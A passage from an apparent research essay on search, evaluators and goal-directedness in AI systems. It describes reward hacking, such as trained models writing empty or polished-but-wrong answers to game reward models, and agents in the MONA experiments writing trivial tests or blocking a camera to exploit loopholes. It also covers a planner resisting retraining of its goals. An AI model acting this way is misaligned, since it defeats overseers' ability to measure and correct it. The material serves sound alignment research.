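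Byrnes's reason for steering is also weaker for language models, because they already have a concept of a paperclip before engineers add search. One steering method Byrnes suggested was to give the system spoken commands, so that the concepts they activated became its goals. Koh and colleagues' web agent is similar in that its evaluator takes the user's instruction as input.

Byrnes worries mainly that a planner may resist attempts to shape its goals. People who understand their own motivations already do this, for example by using productivity tricks to control what they will want later. A capable AI might likewise avoid situations in which training would change its goals. A program that searches only over steps in a proof cannot do this. An agent that can edit files or run code might be able to, but only if its model proposed such a plan and its evaluator scored it highly. In *“The Era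 of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes expects powerful AI to resemble MuZero more than today's language models, so the worry is mainly about future systems.

### The case against maximizing an evaluator's output

Turner also objects to building any agent whose main aim is to find plans that an evaluator, or "grader", rates highly. In Turner's parable, a mother wants her child to work hard and behave well. One version of the child cares about working hard, while another cares only about how his mental model of his mother would rate each plan.

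At first, both children behave well. Then the second notices that his model of his mother rates plans higher when they keep him near the gym teacher, because his mother has a crush on the teacher. When he becomes far more intelligent, he discovers that drawing strange marks on a blackboard makes the model return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. This perfectly achieves his aim of getting a high rating from the model, which no longer has anything to do with working hard.

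Turner concludes that this design makes two parts of a system work against each other. One part searches for anything that gets a high rating, including plans the evaluator rates highly by mistake, and the other has to avoid making those mistakes. The more plans the system compares, the more likely it is that the top-rated plan got its rating by mistake. Turner doesn't object to planning in general. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun is using an evaluation, but is still trying to have fun.

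External search closely fits Turner's description in one respect, because the code of a best-of-16 program represents the task only through the score. Turner expects a reflective agent to avoid plans that would fool its own judgment, but a program that only compares numbers cannot do this. However, the program compares just sixteen answers, all written by a language model, whereas Turner's most extreme examples involve a search through every possible plan.

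Critics replied that considering only a few plans doesn't by itself make a system safe, because its safety then depends on how it generates them. The arithmetic of best-of-n sampling supports both sides. If the model writes a particular misleading answer with probability p, best-of-n returns that answer with probability at most n × p. An answer that the model writes once in a million attempts therefore appears at most 16 times in a million with best-of-16. But the limit gives little protection if earlier training has made the model write misleading answers often.

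The protection is also weaker when the search chooses at every step. If the program samples 20 options at each of ten steps and keeps the highest-scoring one, the factor can be as large as 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. Guided search can therefore produce texts that the model would almost never write by itself. This makes it useful for hard problems but also exposes more of the evaluator's mistakes.

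Critics also argued that giving an agent the right values directly raises a similar problem. Suppose developers want an AI to value diamonds, so they reward it when it seems to make one. If they once mistake a picture of a diamond for a real one, they may teach the AI to value pictures of diamonds. It will then pursue pictures as skilfully as it would have pursued diamonds, without trying to fool anybody. To avoid this, the developers need to judge the AI's behaviour well during training, which takes much the same skill as building a good evaluator.

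Turner answered that values can be imperfect without causing disaster, because an agent that values diamonds has no reason to search for flaws in its own idea of a diamond. The critics replied that an evaluator doesn't have to be perfect either, only good enough that the particular agent using it can't exploit its errors. They added that it could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that could withstand an equally intelligent agent. That judgment is about very capable agents, and it doesn't show that a modest search with a good evaluator will fail.

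The two sides come closer to agreeing about what a plan aims to achieve. Any planner chooses the plan it rates highest, almost by definition. Turner is concerned about a planner whose plans aim at getting a high rating. Search code can't plan in this sense, but the language model that proposes the options might, if it can predict what the evaluator will rate highly. Written criticism helped Antoniades and colleagues' software agent fix a real fault, but similar criticism could also teach a model how to make bad work look finished.

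## What happens when search exploits errors in the scores

A candidate can get a high score because it is good or because the evaluator has overrated it. Search selects for both, so the more candidates it compares, the more the winner's score tends to exceed its true quality. The same problem occurs in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value, and is known as the winner's curse. An overrated winner may still be the best candidate available. Over-optimization begins when further search lowers the true quality of the candidate selected.

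### A simulated evaluator

Suppose half of a model's answers are right. A right answer deserves a score of 1 and a wrong one a score of 0, but the evaluator adds a random error:

score = true quality + error

The table shows how often best-of-n sampling returns a right answer under three kinds of error in the scores. All three are symmetric around zero and have a scale of 1, but they differ in how quickly large errors become rare. Gaussian errors have light tails, so very large ones almost never occur. Cauchy errors have heavy tails, so an error above 100 is only about ten times rarer than one above 10. Laplace errors are in between.

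| Samples | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 73.5% | 69.7% | 62.5% |
| 16 | 86.4% | 73.1% | 57.9% |
| 64 | 92.4% | 73.1% | 52.4% |
| 1,000 | 97.0% | 73.1% | 50.2% |

The columns differ because the same score can be strong or weak evidence that an answer is right, depending on how the errors are distributed. An answer with a score of 10 is either a right answer with an error of 9 or a wrong answer with an error of 10. With Gaussian errors, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the answer is almost certainly right. With Laplace errors, it is 2.7 times as likely. With Cauchy errors, it is only 1.2 times as likely, so the score is weak evidence that the answer is right. Larger samples produce more extreme scores, and when the errors have heavy tails, the most extreme scores are the least informative.

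The scores are inflated even in the Gaussian column. With 1,000 samples, the highest score is typically about 4, although an accurate score would never exceed 1. The selected answer is still right 97% of the time.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this pattern holds whenever true quality has upper and lower limits and the errors are independent of it. The paper calculates that the best number of samples is 5 for the Cauchy case in the table. For two related distributions with somewhat lighter tails, the best number is 11 for one and 22 to 24 for the other.

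Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) earlier proved a similar result for quality without an upper limit in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples. In five of six cases with moderately heavy-tailed errors, quality rose, then began to fall at around 100 to 1,000 samples.

Light tails are not enough if the size of the error depends on the quality of the answer. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider an evaluator that gives right answers higher scores on average but gives wrong answers more variable ones. Both sets of scores are Gaussian. Small samples mostly reflect the averages, so best-of-n helps at first. In large samples the more variable group supplies the highest scores, and accuracy falls towards zero. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest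 right one at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of right and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 apart and the standard deviations differ by 0.5, n* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is about 3,000.

### How many times quality can turn

In practice, nobody knows the distribution of an evaluator's errors in advance. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, look for a rule that does not depend on it. They replace each score with its rank, so that an answer with rank 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the model's answers. Their main theorem applies to selection methods with a single setting, such as n in best-of-n, when raising the setting consistently shifts probability from lower ranks to higher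 ones and the true reward is bounded. Under these conditions, average true reward either moves in one direction as the setting rises or changes direction exactly once.

Khalaf and colleagues' theorem allows four outcomes: more search may help throughout, harm throughout, help at first and then harm, or harm at first and then help. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but only the third outcome is reward hacking.

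The theorem also needs a condition that its statement omits. It holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. Suppose instead that answers are right if their scores rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-n is then right 40% of the time with one sample, 60% with four, 7% with thirty and almost always with ten thousand, so accuracy changes direction twice. Gui and colleagues prove the general version, in which the best-of-n curve never changes direction more times than the curve of true quality against score.

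When there is a single peak, a developer can look for it and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging, and their algorithm, HedgeTune, does it by calibration. It takes a set of answers that have both the evaluator's score and a trusted measure of quality, such as the verdict of a better but more expensive model. For best-of-n, it then finds the n that satisfies

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

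where r(u) is the average true quality of answers with rank u. The left side is the rate at which average quality changes as n grows, so it is zero at the peak.

HedgeTune can also tune a softer rule that samples n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). The pick is random when λ is zero and approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. This rule approximates the tilted policy, where λ corresponds to 1/b. At the best λ, score and true quality are no longer correlated among the answers the rule picks.

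In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the evaluator's scores misleading for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more samples, the tuned soft rule got around 10% more true reward than best-of-n. In another test, they trained small reward models on preferences generated by a larger one, which they treated as the truth. Tuning found the peak when quality rose and then fell, but when the small model disagreed with the larger one from the start, the best setting was to ignore the small model's scores.

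### Errors in real evaluators

Over-optimization is less common in ordinary sampling than theory might suggest. Gui and colleagues examined public data on 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 pairings of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were right at least as often as answers overall. The six exceptions all involved writing code.

Some of these exceptions were severe. Choosing whichever of 32 programs the reward model Starling-7B scored highest gave a correct result 16.5 percentage points less often than taking a single program. The wrong programs with top scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, and more of them were valid code with documentation.

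An unfamiliar input format may also make an evaluator less reliable. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored mathematics answers in the usual format, accuracy peaked at 64 samples and showed no clear decline up to 256. When it received each answer alone, as if a user had written it, accuracy peaked at 4 samples and was 6 points lower at 256. Hiding the question but keeping the usual format caused no clear decline, so the missing question can't fully explain the drop.

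Process reward models have failed badly under stronger optimization pressure. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two families, Skywork and Qwen, on competition mathematics. They trained a small language model to earn high scores from one reward model at a time, with no reward for correct answers. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

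The two failures match what the evaluators learned to measure. The Qwen evaluator checks for the first wrong step, and the trained model learned to write only a sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which contains no mistakes. The Skywork evaluator estimates the chance of success, and the model learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. Rewording these solutions without changing the mathematics removed 43% of the gain in score, so much of the gain came from style.

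Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much they could raise the scores of flawed solutions by adding text optimized for that purpose. The small Skywork evaluator's average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95, the 7-billion-parameter version's barely changed, and the Qwen evaluator's fell. Yet the Qwen evaluator was the one that training exploited completely, so withstanding this kind of added text is only weak evidence that an evaluator will withstand other kinds of pressure.

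These results are a reason to be cautious about search, but they don't measure its effect, because training can also make a model write the empty sentence every time.

### Errors in a learned model of the world

A planner can also go wrong by mispredicting what its actions will do. MuZero runs this risk because it plans with a learned model of the game. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the reward the learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence earned.

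The predictions were accurate a step or two ahead but got worse further into the future. They were also worse for action sequences that the agent rarely chose, because MuZero learns its model from its own play. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made very inaccurate predictions about the better policies that the same agents learned later. Deeper search cannot find a good plan if the model predicts that the plan will turn out badly.

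He and colleagues tested the effect on planning by removing the learned policy's influence, so that the search explored all actions equally. They also replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the learned model, which made the model the main source of error. This search partly worked in Cart Pole and failed completely in the other two games.

The search did much better when the policy's probabilities were restored. Those probabilities steer it towards likely actions, which the model predicts well. This saves time and limits the search's exposure to the model's errors, but it also steers the search away from unusual plans that might be better. In Breakout, planning with the learned model never outperformed the policy alone.

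Language-model agents would face the same problem if they planned with a learned simulation of a website, as Koh and colleagues suggested for actions that cannot be undone. The simulation would probably be least reliable for unusual actions, which most need a safe trial.

### A goal of scoring well, or no stable goal

One reading of these failures is that the system competently pursues the evaluator's score. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, the score kept rising with n after true quality had begun to fall. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) rises with n when the score is the utility, but when right answers are the utility, MEG in the Cauchy simulation peaks at only 0.03 with five samples and is almost zero again at a thousand. This reading treats the evaluator's output as the objective, as Turner does when criticizing agents that optimize a grader.

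The other interpretation is that the system has no stable goal outside the range of its training data. The score tracks success for candidates like those in the training data, but for unfamiliar ones it may track something else or nothing at all. If the system's target changes as it searches further, it isn't steering towards any one outcome.

The readings imply different results if engineers repair only the evaluator. If the system competently pursues the score, the same search should become good at the real task as soon as the scores are accurate, and more search should help again. If the pursuit depends on familiar data, retraining the evaluator should help only with candidates like those in the new data, and the failure should return with a longer search or a less familiar task.

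Experiments that replace a learned component with an exact one support the first prediction. When He and colleagues replaced MuZero's learned model with the true rules, the same search improved on the policy far more in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Wei and colleagues report that search is more efficient with a perfect verifier than with a learned process reward model. The gain can still be small if the language model proposes few good options, as Koh and colleagues found when they gave their web agent the true reward.

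Partial repairs fit the second prediction better. Suppose an evaluator badly misjudges one answer in 10,000. Gui and colleagues show that errors this rare can change the success rate by at most about one percentage point with 100 samples, but can decide the result with 10,000 or more. Halving the share of misjudged answers roughly doubles the number of samples it takes for the errors to matter. No test with a limited number of samples can rule out a decline with more samples.

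The result also depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. In the simulation they are random, so the overrated answers have nothing in common and search favors no particular kind of answer. But the overrated programs in Gui and colleagues' work shared a polished look, and the model trained against the Qwen evaluator repeatedly wrote the same empty sentence. These systems reliably produced a particular result that nobody wanted. So the idea that goal pursuit breaks down on unfamiliar data is reassuring for safety only if the errors have no pattern.

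### What it costs to limit search

The simplest protection is to compare fewer candidates, but whether it helps depends on how the errors are distributed. In the simulation, stopping at 4 samples instead of 1,000 raises accuracy from 50.2% to 62.5% with Cauchy errors but lowers it from 97.0% to 73.5% with Gaussian errors. A fixed limit therefore loses most of the benefit of a good evaluator.

Gui and colleagues set the limit separately for each combination of reward model and task. On half of the data, they checked whether the top-scoring answers were worse than average and, if so, chose a smaller number of samples. On the other half, accuracy in the six failing cases was 9.2 percentage points higher than when always using 32 samples. The average gain over all 65 cases was 0.9 points. A soft selection rule did about as well. Both methods need questions with known answers.

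Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that doesn't need known answers. It fits two bell curves to the scores, assumes that the curve with the higher average belongs to the right answers, and calculates n* from them. The assumption fails if the evaluator scores wrong answers higher on average. Starling-7B did this on code, ranking a right program above a wrong one only 39% of the time.

Another common limit is to keep the system close to the original language model, but how well this works also depends on the tails of the score distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores have heavy tails, a policy can reach any average score with almost no Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model by occasionally producing an enormously overrated answer. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids this extreme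 for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, because its average score grows no faster than a power of log n. For some of these distributions, true quality can still fall back to the average.

Engineers can also have the search lower uncertain scores before comparing candidates, which is called pessimistic selection. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies this method and shows that it helps in a simplified model with Gaussian rewards. However, it may cause a good but unusual answer to lose to an ordinary one.

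When a search chooses at every step, small errors in the scores can build up over a long answer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that backtracking can prevent this. Backtracking takes extra computation, and the minimum needed is still an open question.

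## What training with values and search writes into the weights

The search methods described so far don't change the language model's weights, so removing the evaluator and the search code would restore the original model. Training can make their effects permanent. The model may learn which options the evaluator scores highly, or it may learn to search. It is a mesa-optimizer only if it searches for options that score high on an objective of its own.

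### Credit for each step

Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. In actor-critic training, the policy is the "actor" and a learned value function, the "critic", supplies the expectation:

change in weights ∝ A_t × gradient of log p(action | state)

A_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

In the three-step mathematics problem from the first section, the value was 0.3 at the start, 0.6 after the model chose algebra and 0.8 after a correct calculation. If the model then writes the wrong answer, the three advantages are +0.3, +0.2 and −0.8. Training reinforces the first two steps and discourages only the last.

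Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method without a critic, compares finished attempts at the same problem. Each attempt k gets the advantage

A_k = (R_k − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If three of ten answers are correct, each correct answer gets +1.45 and each wrong one gets −0.62. Every token in an answer gets that answer's number, so the attempt that used algebra but ended in a slip also makes the model less likely to choose algebra.

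Over many attempts, the two methods favour the same choices. Without the division, GRPO gives an attempt that chooses algebra +0.7 when it succeeds, which happens 60% of the time, and −0.3 when it fails. The average is +0.3, which the critic gave after a single attempt. An accurate critic therefore makes training less noisy without changing what training rewards on average. An inaccurate critic can change what training rewards, because the model learns to reach states that the critic overrates. Training a model with a critic is thus weak evidence that it is more goal-directed than one trained with GRPO.

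### Copying the results of a search

AlphaZero's network learns from search more directly. Training adjusts the network's move probabilities p to match the shares of visits that each move received in the search, by minimizing

L = − Σ_a (share of visits to a) × log p(a)

In the earlier choice between A and B, the model gave B a probability of 30%, and a search gave B 72 of its 100 visits because the evaluator scored B higher. If training copies that result perfectly, the model will choose B 72% of the time without search. A second search, starting from the new probabilities, gives B 90 visits, and a third, run after the model is trained on that result, gives it 97. After three rounds of copying, the model's signed maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measured without search and with the evaluator's scores as the utility, has risen from −0.08 to 0.56.

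Copying also makes the system harder to retarget. Swapping the two scores gave A 90 of 100 visits with the original model, but only 53 with the model after three rounds, because the old objective now also affects the search through the model's probabilities. Developers who correct the evaluator at this stage would also have to retrain the model.

In this example the model has learned to prefer B but has not learned to search. Real networks face many more positions, and it is an open question how much of what they learn is a store of good choices. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues studied what search contributes to MuZero by training versions that used it for some purposes but not others. Their eight tasks included Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. In the table,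 0% is the performance of an untrained network and 100% is that of the full MuZero program.

| Search supplies the training targets | Search picks actions during training | Search picks actions in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, only one step of look-ahead | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No, only one step of look-ahead | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
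| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

This is the cleanest evidence in this section about search, since the versions differ only in where they use it. Search during training improved both the choices that the network copied and the situations from which it learned. The network's weights retained most of the gain after search was removed, except in Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, where search during the test remained important.

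The results give less support to the idea that the network learned to search. Agents that looked only two steps ahead during training performed reasonably well even in Sokoban and Go, so the network did not need targets from deep search. Search also helped little in unfamiliar settings. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on up to 100 mazes of a small Pac-Man game and tested them on new ones. Searching with an exact simulator helped somewhat, but performance levelled off far below that of agents trained on the new mazes.

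Another test replaced MuZero's search with one that tried every action in turn and relied only on the value estimates. Performance collapsed, even with an exact simulator. In Sokoban, choosing the action with the highest estimated value was much worse than following the policy without search. The value estimates were probably wrong for actions that the policy rarely took. Training had fitted the value function and the policy to each other, and the value function did not work on its own as a description of the goal.

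### Critics and trees for long tasks

Language-model developers largely replaced critics with methods such as GRPO, but in 2026 several groups brought critics back to train agents. An agent may call tools a hundred times before it gets a single reward, and GRPO penalises every useful early step for a late mistake. Waiting for a whole group of long attempts to finish is also slow.

Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, combine a critic with extra attempts from the middle of a task. Their agents periodically replace a long history with a summary, and the training program can restart from any of these points. It then blends the critic's estimate V with the average result G of n continuations:

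blended value = (κV + nG) / (κ + n)

With κ = 1, as in most of the experiments, a critic's estimate of 0.8 and three continuations averaging 1/3 give a blended value of 0.45. The differences between successive blended values are the advantages used to train the policy, and the critic is trained to predict G.

Extra continuations take a lot of compute, so the program samples them where they should reduce the critic's error most. Suppose the critic scored two states at 0.8 each, and the program sampled one continuation from each. If one succeeded and the other failed, the formula gives the state with the unexpected failure six times the priority of the other.

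Jiang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model and compared this method with GRPO and VinePPO, which samples continuations from intermediate states but has no critic. All three methods generated the same amount of text per training step.

| Training | Research questions (BrowseComp-Plus) | Legal reasoning (DeonticBench) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 29.7% | 45.9% |
| GRPO | 48.2% | 52.4% |
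| VinePPO | 46.6% | 49.4% |
| FOCUS | 55.4% | 56.5% |

On the research questions, reinforcement learning without a critic accounts for 18.5 of the 25.7 points gained. The other 7.2 come from the critic and the extra continuations together, and the comparison with GRPO cannot separate their effects. Another test suggests that neither is enough unless the continuations start from the right states. When the program chose the states at random, accuracy on legal reasoning was 52.7%, about the same as with GRPO. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the lead over GRPO on legal reasoning was only 2.0 points, which could be chance.

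The agents also behaved differently late in training. Those trained with GRPO made far fewer tool calls and often submitted an answer immediately after summarizing their progress, even when they still had material to read, while those trained with FOCUS kept investigating. Jiang and colleagues suspect that giving a whole attempt the same credit reinforces early submissions that happen to succeed. If so, estimates for each stage help an agent keep using its capabilities over a long task, which is what Everitt and colleagues mean by goal-directedness, though neither group has tested that link.

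Trees can help without a critic. In *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), TreeOPSD has the agent make four complete attempts at a question, then branch two more off each one at random points. This gives twelve results for roughly the computation of eight complete attempts. The method passes the results back up the tree and credits each turn according to the results of the attempts that share it.

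The program converts this credit into a target for each turn, q = 1/2 + credit/τ, where 1/2 means leaving the turn's probability unchanged. With twelve results and the standard settings, τ is 12.7. A credit of 1.27 gives q = 0.6, so training raises the probability of that turn's tokens until they are, on average, 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely as before. Ordinary policy-gradient training also raises or lowers probabilities, but it has no target at which to stop.

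Zou and colleagues tested the effect of branching by itself. With a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four sets of research questions was 11.3% with eight separate attempts and 15.5% with branched attempts. On questions that needed fewer steps, the difference was half a percentage point. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the full method reached 21.2% on the research questions, compared with 16.2% for GRPO. A method that used the same trees without the stopping points reached 17.6%, so most of the gain over GRPO came from how training used the credit.

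In both projects, the search tree exists only during training. The trained agent follows a single path, like any other language-model agent, and its accuracy does not show whether it compares alternatives internally.

### Giving the model control of the search

A model can also learn to run the search itself. In *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), one language model works in two roles. In one role, it reads a short summary of every saved state, picks a state to return to and writes an instruction for what to do there. In the other, it carries out the instruction, then saves a new state or proposes a solution. The surrounding program stores and restores the states, but has no formula for selecting them and no evaluator that scores them.

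Training treats the entire search as one attempt, with a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 otherwise. A GRPO-style method applies this reward to every choice the model made during the search, including when to go back and when to stop. The program also penalizes invalid tool calls and, in research tasks, work that strays from the instruction, but nothing rewards a particular shape of search tree.

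After training, a 4-billion-parameter model answered 48.8% of a set of research questions correctly. An agent that kept its whole history in one sequence answered 41.5% correctly, and FoldAgent, an agent that condenses finished parts of its work, answered 42.8%. A 9-billion-parameter model fixed 54.9% of a set of software faults, compared with 43.3% for FoldAgent. Li and colleagues found that the tree design already gave the highest accuracy on the research questions before any reinforcement learning, so these results do not show how much training on whole searches adds.

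AlphaZero-style search chooses branches using a rule in the code, whereas in TreeFlex that rule is in the model's weights. TreeFlex's objective comes partly from the prompt and partly from the preferences the model learned in training. It has no evaluator, so it can't be retargeted by replacing one. The model writes its choices as text, which lets an observer see which branches it considered, though not necessarily why it chose one.

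### Does training favour a learned search?

TreeFlex gives the model a tree to navigate. It is harder to say when training will produce a search that nobody designed. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of their 2019 work on learned optimization, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues discuss which tasks and training methods make this more likely.

Their main argument concerns variety. Training can do the work of finding good actions in advance, by tuning rules of thumb, or it can produce an algorithm that finds them when needed. Rules are enough for noughts and crosses. In a varied environment, though, the effort of tuning has to cover every kind of situation, while a search can put all its effort into the one at hand. They express this in a toy model, measuring effort in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining possibilities:

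total effort per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

- P is the effort available in training.
- N is the number of different situations, each needing its own policy.
- x is the effort that the learned algorithm applies to each situation when it runs.
- f(x) is the training effort needed to produce an algorithm that can do this.

If an algorithm takes 200 bits to produce and contributes 10 bits in each situation, then with ten situations each one loses 20 bits of tuning and gains 10, so rules are better. With a hundred situations, each loses only 2 bits and gains 10, so search is better. The break-even point is N = f(x)/x, which here is 200/10, or 20 situations. In this model the situations have nothing in common, which exaggerates the case for search.

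Training could also produce search if it favours solutions with short descriptions. A method for solving any maze takes fewer words to describe than the list of turns through a long one, so such training might produce the general method even when it uses only one maze.

Several other conditions affect whether language models learn to pursue goals through search. Predicting people may require reasoning about how they pursue goals, and a network that can do this might reuse the same machinery to pursue goals itself. This condition applies especially to language models because they learn mostly from text that people wrote. Memory also helps, because a search needs somewhere to keep intermediate results, and a model that writes out its reasoning can read it back. But training proceeds by small improvements, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of it is in place.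 A penalty on running time also discourages search.

Hubinger and colleagues write that programmed optimization, such as Monte Carlo tree search, "might decrease the benefit of mesa-optimizers". If the surrounding code already searches, the network benefits less from learning to search itself. For language models, this suggests that external search makes the model less likely to become an optimizer, even though the combined system is more of one.

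The suggestion is plausible for a network that always works inside the search, but weaker for one that learns to copy it. Such a network gets a better training score by predicting what the search will find, and one way to do that is to look ahead itself. The targets also vary with every position, and Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be useful under that condition. Learning to copy the search could therefore teach the network to search, even though the attached search makes this less necessary. AlphaGo Zero's network learned a great deal from its search but was still more than 2,000 Elo points weaker without it, so any look-ahead the network learned did not replace the program's search.

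In *Inner search processes are not compute efficient*, Vendrov rejects the simplicity argument. Programmers value short code because their time is limited, and code that searches for an answer is usually short. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights, instead tunes a computation of fixed size, with perhaps 50 sequential steps and a fixed amount of memory. Trying out candidate answers takes up steps and memory that the network could use for better rules of thumb, so Vendrov expects training to produce a loose collection of such rules in most cases.

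Vendrov makes an exception for randomly generated mazes, which have few regularities to exploit, so a network trained on them might learn to search. The argument also doesn't apply to controllers, and a capable controller could be dangerous too.

Part of the dispute is about what "search" means. Vendrov means a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, means any general method that takes in a problem and returns a solution, including breaking the problem into parts and reasoning by analogy. Wentworth replied that, with general-purpose shortcuts, such methods need much less computation than trying every candidate. The two claims are compatible, because a network could solve problems in a general way while evaluating very few candidates.

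Reasoning models weaken Vendrov's argument in one respect. A network that writes thousands of tokens before answering is no longer limited to 50 sequential steps, so it can search in text much more easily than within a single pass. The argument is strongest for what happens inside one pass, and only studies of the network's internal computation can test it there.

### What small transformers learn from reward

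Two studies mathematically analyse what reinforcement learning can produce in very small transformers. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that starts at the root of a hidden tree in which every junction has k branches. At each step the agent sees where it is and whether it has reached a junction, a dead end or the goal. It can go down a branch or back up. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal.

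Policy-gradient training, starting from weights of zero and without any examples, provably teaches the network depth-first search, in which the agent follows a branch to its end, backs up, and tries the next. One part of the network tracks which branches the agent has tried, and another detects dead ends. After training only on trees one level deep, the agent's success on trees of depth l falls roughly as 1/k^(l−1), because it has not learned to leave a junction whose branches are all dead ends. It learns this with further training on trees two levels deep, and then almost always succeeds on much deeper trees.

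Discounting the reward affects the order of the search. Without discounting, every search that finds the goal earns the same reward, however long it takes. If the goal is more often down some branches than others, a discount factor slightly below 1 makes the best policy try the likeliest branches first. Experiments confirmed that policies learn this order in training.

The study isolates reinforcement learning because it uses neither a value function nor a programmed search. It shows that reward alone can produce a search procedure that generalizes beyond its training. However, Yang and colleagues heavily simplified the setting by fixing most of the network's connections in advance and choosing the order of training. The learned procedure also differs from mesa-optimization as Hubinger and colleagues define it, and is instead what Demski calls a controller. The agent explores by moving, and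 the environment labels the goal, so the network does not compare possible plans against an objective before acting.

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), Wang, Shen and colleagues compared policy gradients with Q-learning, which trains a model to estimate the value of every available action. They used each method to train a single-layer transformer, which had first learned from example paths, to write a valid path between two points in a graph of 100 points with one-way links.

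They showed that when the reward is 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise, the policy-gradient loss equals the loss for imitating the model's own successful attempts. Policy-gradient training has an advantage over ordinary imitation because the model explores and finds valid paths that the examples did not contain. But without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the transformer ended up writing only one path for each pair of points, and continued training then lowered its accuracy on new pairs.

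With the penalty, training converges to the tilted policy from the section on search at every point that keeps any probability. The score is the chance that a step belongs to a valid path, and a weaker penalty gives this score more weight. Reinforcement learning can therefore train the weights to do roughly what an evaluator and a soft selection rule would do from outside, without a separate evaluator.

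Q-learning failed completely when it had only the final reward. The estimates for different steps became equal, and accuracy fell almost to zero. It worked when the model also lost a point for every step between unconnected points. The estimate for each next point then approached

(1 if a link leads there, otherwise 0) + (1 if the target is reachable from there, otherwise 0) − 1

so every useful step scored 1. This version kept a variety of valid paths and did much better on new pairs than policy gradients. Wang and colleagues therefore do not isolate the benefit of a value function, since the successful version also had more informative rewards. Their formula does show how a network can plan without searching: it picks each step by combining two stored facts, and never compares whole paths. This is close to the kind of solution that Vendrov expects.

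### Stopping later rewards from shaping earlier actions

In all these methods, a reward at the end of a task reinforces the steps that led to it. A critic assigns credit to those steps through its value estimates, while GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit. This teaches a model to plan ahead, but it can also teach the model to take early steps that later cause it to be evaluated incorrectly.

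Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested what happens when training removes this connection. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses actions to maximize

r(s, a) + E[ V(next state) ]

Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), instead maximizes

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where the approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The model can still learn far-sighted behaviour, but only behaviour whose usefulness the overseer foresees. What actually happens afterwards has no effect on how training treats the action.

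Farquhar and colleagues tried both kinds of training in three environments, each with a loophole that takes several steps to exploit. They trained Gemini 1.5 Flash in the first two and a simple agent in the third, which was a grid.

| Task | Loophole | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write ten tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct but very easy tests | High measured reward, poor programs | Lower measured reward, better programs |
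| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on it | Hint at the nationality in the rewritten text | Decisions depend on nationality | Decisions do not depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera with one box, then push in both | Blocks the camera | Pushes in one box |

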